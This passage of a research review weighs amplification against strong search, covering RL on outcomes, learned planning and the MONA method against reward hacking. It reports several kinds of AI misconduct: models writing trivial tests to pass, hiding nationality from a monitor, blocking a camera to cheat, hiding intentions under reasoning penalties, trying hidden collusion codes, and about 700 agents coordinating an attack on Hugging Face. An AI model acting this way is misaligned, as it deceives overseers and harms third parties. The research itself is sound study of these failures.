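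Meyerson and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the system split up the problem itself. One call to the model proposed a way to turn a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine their answers. Other calls voted on the proposals. The system repeated this to a fixed depth, solved the small problems and voted again on the combined answers. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, many more than the same model solved alone. This comes closer to what amplification needs, but long multiplication is another task that people have known how to break into steps for centuries, and the model's training data describes it many times.

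Recursive language models handle longer and less regular material. In the system that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model uses a program to explore a long document. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), it reads fragments, calls itself on subquestions and adds their answers to a growing record. On OOLONG, a benchmark for long documents, it still did well at a million tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads), where models that read everything in one pass got substantially worse.

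The model chooses which parts of the text to read, unlike the fixed program that cut up novels for GPT-3. After reading the end of a mystery, it could in principle go back to chapter two with a new question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict form of the method in which each call has access only to its own workspace and returns only its answer to the call that made it. This is very close to HCH with a model in the person's place. The gain on OOLONG is good evidence that models can sometimes find a useful way to divide a task by themselves. It is less relevant to inventing something, because the document already contains the information needed for the answer.

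Short steps can also work when people can't understand them. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) repeatedly updates internal numbers and then revises its answer. With only seven million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and beat much larger models of the time. Stronger systems have since passed that score easily. The method resembles Christiano's "think longer" version of amplification, except that nobody can read the internal numbers. It is therefore evidence that repeating short steps adds ability, but not that this works when each step has to be understandable.

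Teams of AI agents that do research on the web also have to divide up open-ended questions. Anthropic reported in "How we built our multi-agent research system" (2025) that a lead model with several assistants did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test. However, the teams used far more computing power, typically about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing up the work.

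Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison in "Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" (2025), giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The agents in a team had to use part of their token budget to communicate, while a single agent already had all the information.

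These results fit well with the weather station arithmetic, where splitting work helps as long as the parts don't affect one another too much. They also raise a problem for repeated amplification, because Kim and colleagues found that teams added little, or made things worse, once a single agent could already do about 45% of a task. If better models gain less from working together, Christiano's loop could stop improving before it reaches the ability he hopes for. But the teams were general-purpose and used 2025 models that nobody had trained through many rounds to split up work and combine the results.

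### The price of small steps

Christiano's 2018 remark that even a tenfold slowdown would all but doom a project sets a demanding standard for cost. The overheads in these experiments vary a good deal:

| Experiment | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, toy algorithms | About 2 times the computation per question in training |
| Meyerson and colleagues, 20-disk puzzle | At least 3 calls per move |
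| Meyerson and colleagues, multiplication, if k = 3 | At least 32 calls for one split |
| Anthropic, web research | Nearly 4 times the tokens of a single agent |

The figure for multiplication follows from the procedure. With k set to 3, choosing how to split the problem takes at least eight calls, five for proposals and three or more for votes. Each of the two smaller problems takes at least eight more, and so does combining their answers, for a total of at least 32. The calls may be short, and many can run at the same time, so the procedure needn't cost 32 times as much as one direct answer or take 32 times as long. But a deeper tree repeats most of these calls at every split.

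None of these numbers measures how much a whole project slows down, which is what Christiano was talking about. To measure that, small steps should be compared with the best method available to someone who doesn't care whether the steps are small. A rival would solve the Towers of Hanoi with a short program, not a million calls to a language model. When human attention is the scarce resource, though, splitting the work can save a great deal of it, as it did with the novels.

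Organization could easily take more work than voting. If 90% of an assembly's effort went into managing itself, it would need ten times as much work as the task alone, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. The participant who suggested those percentages hoped that distillation would remove most of the management from the finished model. The 2018 experiments give this idea some support, since their models learned to answer without running the hand-written procedures, which would have been inefficient on every task. But a distilled model saves this effort only by dropping the separate steps that its overseers could have checked.

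## Where the strongest systems get their ability

Most of the experiments on small steps used tasks that people already knew how to divide up, so systems that have led difficult benchmarks are better evidence of whether hard work needs strong search. Researchers have looked for strong search in all three places where it could happen, which are training, the trained network and the way a system combines calls.

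### Training on outcomes

Today's reasoning models begin as base models, which have learned only to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then give the model mathematics or programming problems. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of outcome-based training.

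A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. One with reward r gets the score

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

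This is a search in which the attempts are the candidates and the checking program is the criterion. If all eight attempts fail, the model has no success to compare them with and learns nothing from that problem. A solution that the model would write once in 2^60 attempts will, in practice, never turn up. Training can reach such a solution only if easier problems first teach the model something that makes it much more likely.

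How far this can go is disputed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a single attempt, the trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them, in mathematics, in programming and on problems with pictures. Yue and colleagues also followed one model, with seven billion parameters, as its training went on. These are its results on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

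| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models solved few problems that their base models did not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model given many attempts solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

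A model given many attempts may also reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in one set of school-level questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it gave sound reasoning at least once. They concluded that training on outcomes mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Unlike the models trained on outcomes, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve more problems than the base model when both were given many attempts.

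Raising a solution's chance from 1 in 256 to near certainty takes 8 bits of selection. That makes a large practical difference, since someone would otherwise have to read about 256 answers to find the right one. But it is far less than the 60 bits in the earlier example of a plan with 20 choices, and no feasible number of attempts would supply the other 52.

### Evidence that training can add ability

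In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it could solve some problems the base model failed however many attempts it made. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), these gains were on tasks where the base model had done poorly, particularly puzzles that use letters to form two-dimensional patterns. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a more extreme case, in which a model that had solved none of one family of synthetic puzzles in 128 attempts solved all of them after training in stages.

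It is hard to know whether a method that looks new in an ordinary language model was somewhere in the billions of pages the model learned from. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on strings of letters. The network learned to apply rules such as "replace *ae* with *c*" and "replace *bc* with *a*", one replacement at a time. They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution was too long to fit in the space the network had for its answer.

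During training the network began to combine replacements. With the two rules above, *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*, but the network learned to go straight from *bae* to *a*. It later reused such shortcuts on new problems. On the two hardest levels, the original network had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained one reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Another copy, which learned only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. Many of the shortcuts it learned were invalid, because a successful attempt can contain useless or wrong steps, which the copy also learned to imitate.

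Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when a language model with four billion parameters learned to simplify logic circuits. In both cases, training built the new procedure out of steps the model could already perform. Training also strongly favored compressing those steps, because the network's answers had to be short. Christiano and colleagues expected distillation to produce this kind of shortcut.

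Other studies have examined when training adds new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains only when earlier training had left room for them and the new problems were difficult for the model but within reach. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training on outcomes taught models that had learned separate mathematical skills to link three to five problems in a chain, but only if they had already seen examples that linked two. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that getting better at individual steps is enough for a model to carry out complex reasoning that it couldn't before.

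### A second look at the crossing curves

Yue and colleagues' main evidence was that the curves for base and trained models crossed as the number of attempts rose. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossings could be due to chance in nine publicly released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four showed a visible crossing, but only one met Yang's criterion, and only before correction for testing many models. The limit on answer length also affected the comparison. At one common limit, a base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%, which made the base model look worse than it was.

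Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a much higher limit. The two smaller models fell behind their base model, but the two larger ones didn't clearly do so. One of the smaller models, ProRL's, was 11.4 percentage points ahead of its base model with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. So the model that Nvidia's researchers had used as evidence for new ability had also lost some of its base model's ability on these problems.

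The average hides large differences between problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Yang found that training usually helps with hard problems, but that in 2% to 3% of cases the model settles on a single wrong answer and repeats it. Often the base model already favoured that answer. These few problems account for the whole loss at high numbers of attempts.

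Yang also trained several versions of one small base model and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. All the versions trained on outcomes fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version that learned by copying examples stayed ahead throughout.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead attributes such losses to continued practice on problems that the model can already solve. It also reports that the same training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. However, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve a few of these problems. Likewise, the trained model may still be able to solve a few of the problems it appears to have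 lost.

The case for selection is stronger on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In another experiment, though, a longer training run modestly improved reasoning.

### Four tokens in a hundred

If training only selects among answers the base model can already give, a better way of sampling from that model might work as well as training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported a sampling method that matched outcome-based training without changing any weights. The method favours answers that, taken as a whole, have a high probability under the base model.

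Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and got a smaller benefit. The method helped somewhat on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Outcome-based training raised their small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The choices differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain.

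Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. The rest came from choices later in the solution, such as stopping to check whether two families of answers overlapped. Each borrowed token changes what the base model goes on to write, so a few can redirect a solution thousands of tokens long.

This makes such a system harder to judge by its steps. An overseer who read a random sample of tokens would see almost only the work of a model that imitates text. The few tokens that make the system more capable come from the model that learned by trial and error, and they look ordinary out of context.

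These studies suggest that outcome-based training mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and can also teach them to combine existing skills into new procedures. Most of the studies used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and problems with a single correct answer. The leading laboratories train far larger models for longer, and they publish little about what their base models could do with thousands of attempts.

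The first part of this evidence gives some support to Christiano's side, since it suggests that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from learning to predict human writing. But selection by outcomes is still a search, even if it adds only 8 bits, and it strengthens whatever leads to a right answer, including habits nobody intended. If training can also assemble new procedures, some of them may be ones that no person would recognize or approve.

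### Sampling and judging at run time

Systems can also search after training by producing many candidate answers and choosing among them. This is search in the assembly, the easiest kind to study because people wrote the program that runs it.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows how a hidden rule changes a few coloured grids, then asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. The system makes up to 29 attempts with models from three companies. In some attempts the model reads the grid as text, in others it looks at a picture, and in others it writes a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, then read all the attempts and their reasoning together, and each picks two answers as the most likely to be correct. The system submits the two highest-scoring answers,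 since the rules allow two guesses.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), is organized more like a research group. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with a mathematician and assigns each one to another agent. These agents search the literature, write programs and ask for proofs, and reviewer agents check the results for mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the system on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of problems meant to resemble short research projects.

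| System | Test | Underlying model alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | ARC-AGI-2, unpublished puzzles | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 72.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48% |

Neither comparison gives both systems equal resources. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle and Land's system cost $38.99, though failed requests probably inflated the second figure. Land's system also used two other companies' models. Epoch AI limited how many tokens Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. Some of each improvement must come from the extra resources. But these systems use those resources to generate more candidates and check them more carefully, so the scores are still good evidence that run-time search adds ability.

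In Land's results on the public puzzles, the search produced at least one correct attempt for 144 of the 167 test grids. Choosing the two most common answers for each grid would have solved 120. The judges solved 127 by choosing among the attempts and one more by combining parts of several wrong attempts. For one grid, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges picked the single attempt that was right. They rejected a correct answer 17 times. In one of those puzzles, the examples show water flowing down, and the new grid adds walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges rejected the few that accounted for them.

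Some of Land's findings count against doing everything in small steps. Judges who saw the complete reasoning of every attempt did better than judges who scored attempts separately. Telling the models to follow a prescribed method made their ideas more alike and their results worse, and the simple ways of splitting up puzzles that he tried did the same. Because each full run cost about $2,400, he did not run controlled comparisons for most of these choices, so the findings are one developer's experience. They are consistent with Wentworth's worry about problems that don't factor.

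The co-mathematician comes closer to the case that interested Yudkowsky, in which nobody knows the steps in advance. Zheng and colleagues write that planning research beforehand is often impossible, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. In one project, an agent wrote a program to test a mathematician's conjecture and found that it was false for the first two cases but seemed true afterwards. After also finding that its intended proof wouldn't work, the agent revised the conjecture and asked another agent for a new approach. This led to a claimed proof that mathematicians were still checking when the paper appeared. The system divided up this work itself, but the proof came from a powerful reasoning model rather than from steps small enough for a person to do.

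The same system produced a real example of a search finding a judge's mistakes. When an agent couldn't repair a faulty argument, repeated revision sometimes produced one that was still wrong but whose error the reviewer could no longer find. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say it was relatively rare. Revising until the reviewers approved was enough to cause it, even though nobody designed the agents to deceive them.

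Newer models have since passed both of these scores. Land expected this for his own system and thought better models would reduce the advantage of the systems built around them. If so, work that a visible search did at first may later happen inside a network or during its training, where it is harder to inspect. Distillation is also meant to move this work into the network.

### Chess without a search program

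In "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning after a given legal move in a given position. To play, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction, without searching through the opponent's replies.

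The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a level that few human players reach. Its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower. It had trouble finishing games it was winning easily, because several moves looked equally good and it had no memory of what it had tried. In some of these positions, Ruoss and colleagues let the chess engine Stockfish pick among the best moves.

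Stockfish, a search program, produced the network's training data. It evaluated about 15 billion combinations of position and move, searching for up to 50 milliseconds on each, which would take about 24 years on a single processor. The network learned to predict these evaluations, so its strength is evidence that training can store the results of a great deal of search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish still finished about 400 Elo points ahead with a similar time limit, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one. AlphaGo Zero's network was also far weaker without search.

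Even this player searches a little by the definition of search used for lock codes and weather stations, since it scores about 30 legal moves and keeps the best. More importantly, the program's short code doesn't show what happens between the network's layers. The network might recognize good moves from patterns, or it might work out what would follow from each move.

### Look-ahead inside a network

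Researchers use two main methods to find out. A probe is a simple program that tries to read a particular fact, such as the move after next, from the numbers inside the network. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Researchers therefore also intervene, for example by replacing some of those numbers with the ones the network produced for a different position. If the network's choice of move changes, the replaced numbers affected that choice.

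Jenner and colleagues used both methods in "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (2024). They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, with its search switched off. They picked puzzles in which the right first move makes sense only because of a later one. Interfering with what the network had stored about the square where the later move would land impaired its choice of first move more than interfering with other squares usually did. A probe could also identify the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

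This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only in puzzles chosen because they require it. It doesn't show that the network searches, because a network could represent one promising line of play without comparing it with any others. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz reported signs that the same network can consider more than one line and look up to seven moves ahead, though this depended heavily on the position. Leela's network had also learned from games in which tree search chose the moves, so its training examples again came from search.

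Bush and colleagues report a clearer case in "Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" (2025). Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make it unsolvable. The agent learned only from rewards. It had no search program, no examples from one and no description of how the game would respond to its moves, but its network could update its internal state several times before each move.

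Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the warehouse, where the agent would step and which way it would push a box, which let them watch its plan form. Parts of the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time, and the network abandoned routes that did not work. When the agent had extra time before its first move, its plan improved and it solved more puzzles. Writing a different route into the network's internal numbers often made the agent follow that route instead.

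Outcome-based training can produce a network that searches, even if nobody programs or demonstrates a search. MIRI has long expected this, and the Sokoban agent is one of the best examples. But that agent is a small network in a world of walls and boxes, and its architecture is well suited to planning on a grid. Bush and colleagues also knew in advance what a plan would look like in Sokoban, while researchers have no comparable list of what to look for in a system that writes business plans.

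Some evidence suggests that language models plan. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, with a more readable approximation and traced how one idea led to another. Before the model wrote the first word of the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had internal signals for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted a signal for "green", the model usually ended the line with that word.

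The model considered candidate rhymes and worked backward from one of them, which is a very small search. But it covers only one line of verse, and choosing a rhyme doesn't require predicting how the world will respond. The method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a search this way is weak evidence that there isn't one.

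It's also unclear whether outcome-based training makes language models search more internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents its own arithmetic errors. That finding covers one narrow kind of internal representation. Reasoning models also do much of their searching in the text they write, where they try an approach, notice a problem and go back. People can read that text, but a model needn't write down every alternative it considers.

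### Human-like steps without outcomes

The strongest systems contain a lot of search, often in more than one place. This fits MIRI's argument, but developers had little reason to avoid search, because the rules of chess determine the winner and a program can check the answer to a competition problem. Developers used search where it was easy and effective, which doesn't show that no other method could have worked.

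None of these systems tests Christiano's alternative of small, human-like steps without strong selection for outcomes. Land's candidates and judges were reasoning models, and the co-mathematician's agents choose their own next steps for hours at a time. The chess network learned to copy an engine that uses search. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, even the model that gained coverage by copying solutions took them from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on outcomes.

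Base models come closest to gaining their ability without goal-directed search, because they learn mainly by imitating people. With enough attempts, they could solve most of the problems that versions given further training solved, which is encouraging for Christiano. But a program with access to the answers picked out the correct attempts, while iterated amplification would have to rely on the assembly's own judgment. Base models also learn less purely from people than they used to, since their training text now includes a lot of writing by other models, some of which had learned from outcomes.

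A direct test of Christiano's claim would start with two copies of a base model trained only on human writing. One would go through many rounds of amplification and distillation on hard problems, and the experimenters would use the correct answers only to measure its progress. The other would train on outcomes with the same amount of computing power. If the first model kept up with the second, strong selection by outcomes would look much less necessary. If it stalled early, MIRI's position would be stronger. No one has published such a comparison with models anywhere near the frontier.

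## Whether short-sighted parts keep the whole safe

Even if MIRI is right that a very capable assembly must contain strong search, its developers could try to prevent harmful plans by rewarding each part only for its current step and having an overseer approve that step. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, turned this idea into a training method and tested it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

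In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single action, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Others take several actions that earn nothing separately, as when an agent weakens a test and then passes it. Overseers can easily miss these multi-step hacks because the early steps may look innocent and may corrupt later evaluations.

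MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation s to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards.

The second term teaches the agent to prepare for later rewards, including ones it can get only by cheating. MONA replaces that term with an overseer's judgment:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

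The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but has to score the action without seeing its results.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the immediate result of the agent's action and the reward and approval for that action. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing a deception that would increase only later rewards.

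Christiano had proposed something similar in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents the idea as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the highest-rated one. If the overseer wants a bridge, the agent takes whatever next step the overseer would most approve of, without itself aiming at a finished bridge. Christiano was describing how an agent could choose its actions, while MONA is a rule for assigning rewards in training, and it keeps an ordinary reward for immediate results.

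Either version might teach an agent merely to look good. To address this, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants, thoroughly auditing a random sample of the explanations, and severely punishing subversive ones. Farquhar and colleagues also allow explanations but warn that allowing them can make single-step hacks more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action.

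### Three tests

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a small programming task and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the test cases were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the first model had learned to make the tests trivial. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

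The MONA model was scored the same way, but the scores for its programs didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. Although it earned less reward during training, it wrote better programs, including one that sorted the list in the sorting task.

The second test involved loan applications. The model first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

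Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than this, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

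Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still taught the model to hide the information. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start, so this test is weak evidence that monitoring causes concealment.

The third test used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent got 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. If the honest route takes 5 steps and cheating takes 15, the honest route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and cheating earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so under ordinary training the agent learns to cheat.

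With MONA, the approval for an action was the value of finishing honestly from wherever that action led. A step along the honest route leaves 4 steps to go, worth 0.96, while a step towards the camera might leave 6, worth 0.94. Neither value includes any reward for the second box. The method also worked on a network that the researchers had first trained to cheat every time. The network stopped cheating and pushed in one box, which shows that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

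### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained to maximize the total, and some of the lost reward may come from good strategies that no overseer would have recognized. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have trouble teaching such a move, because the overseer would have to approve it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for much more capable systems, whose hacks people may be unable to detect, and don't recommend it for current ones.

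MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming test, the model could still have written a program that recognized the ten test inputs and returned the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This could severely limit a superhuman system, because a single answer from it might be as hard to check as Yudkowsky's megabytes of instructions for placing atoms.

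MONA removes only one reason for an agent to learn to hack. Training an agent for one step doesn't guarantee that it will care about only that step, as the myopic optimizer Hubinger described would. The agent can still find a long-term hack by chance if the first step happens to win approval, or it can keep aims from earlier training.

The quality of the approval also matters a great deal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the grid result from data the DeepMind researchers released, without repeating the full neural network training. He then replaced the ideal approval with one learned from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour.

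| Training | Cheated | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval neither completed the task nor cheated in about 88% of games. Heath points out that an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and based most comparisons on a single run. Longer training might have taught it the task, the cheat or both. The experiment does show that MONA's near-perfect result depended on an overseer who already knew the value of every position, which no real overseer does.

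### Grading steps while rewarding results

Process-based training, in which an overseer judges the model's steps rather than only the outcome, can still lead to reward hacking if developers train the model to maximize its total reward, as they often do. Ordinary training worked this way in the first two DeepMind tests. The model learned to take steps that satisfied the overseer and also led to a high final reward, whether or not the overseer would have wanted that. MONA used the same scores and avoided the hacking, so the hacking came from letting later rewards shape earlier steps.

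Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar with a much more capable model in "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" (2025). The model was learning to program from rewards for outcomes, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat. When the researchers also penalized such thoughts, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Grading a model's steps as well as its outcomes can therefore leave overseers worse informed than grading outcomes alone.

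Grading steps does have advantages where mistakes are easy to see. In a 2022 study of school mathematics problems, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar numbers of right answers, but that sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a learned reward that behaved much like it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, reported in 2025 that rewarding steps had not worked well for its reasoning model R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right, and using a model to grade the steps made reward hacking more likely.

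In the strict form of process-based training, the final result never affects the reward for a step. The evidence for this form comes from small tests, while the leading reasoning models learned largely from outcomes. Iterated amplification would need the strict form to work on problems much harder than loan summaries.

### The overseer's forecasts

MONA lets the overseer be far-sighted, so MIRI's objection applies again. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent behaves optimally over the whole task. A perfect planner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the value of what can follow. The short-sighted agent makes the same choices because the overseer has done the planning and supplied that value as approval.

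This fits TekhneMakre's conservation law, since the far-sightedness now comes from the overseer. The whole system can therefore plan as far ahead as the overseer can, even though the agent is rewarded for one step at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a second result that is more helpful to Christiano. If the approval for an action is the value of letting a human expert take over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward, because at every step it can take the expert's action or one with a higher value. This is a modest kind of amplification, since the agent's foresight and the limits on what it will try both come from a person.

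To go further, developers would have to improve the forecasts, but some ways of doing this bring the hacks back. In a variant of the loan test, a separate copy of the model, which was not trained further, read each summary and made the decision. The researchers used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that this copy would respond to nationality, although nobody had approved the slant. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a prediction market could also bring the hacks back. Traders might notice the slant and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn one.

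An amplified overseer could have the same problem because it is also an assembly, and the person at the top may see only a number that thousands of others helped to produce. The overseer would have to be universal in Christiano's sense to rule this out.

Even honest and accurate forecasts can lead an overseer to give an assembly too much power. An assembly that runs a company's research might regularly ask for slightly more authority, such as another database, more computers or a larger budget. The overseer correctly predicts that each request will help the research, and approves it. After fifty approvals, the assembly could have powers that nobody would have granted all at once. Resources are useful for almost any purpose, so an overseer who approves whatever looks useful will tend to let the assembly accumulate them, even if no part of it planned to.

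A better overseer would also consider where the fifty requests were leading. That requires reasoning well about power, people and the distant future, so MIRI's question then applies to the overseer. If the overseer is an unaided person, the system can't safely go far beyond human foresight. An AI overseer may itself use a strong search to make its forecasts. MONA still offers some protection, because a harmful plan has to be approved at every step, and people can study the approvals more easily than a plan that exists only in a network's weights.

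### An attack by about 700 agents

Farquhar and colleagues also tried to study cooperation between agents. They set up auctions between two agents and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including a code hidden in their bids, but never settled on one, so the researchers couldn't test whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

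A much larger group of agents did cooperate in July 2026, against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

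Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

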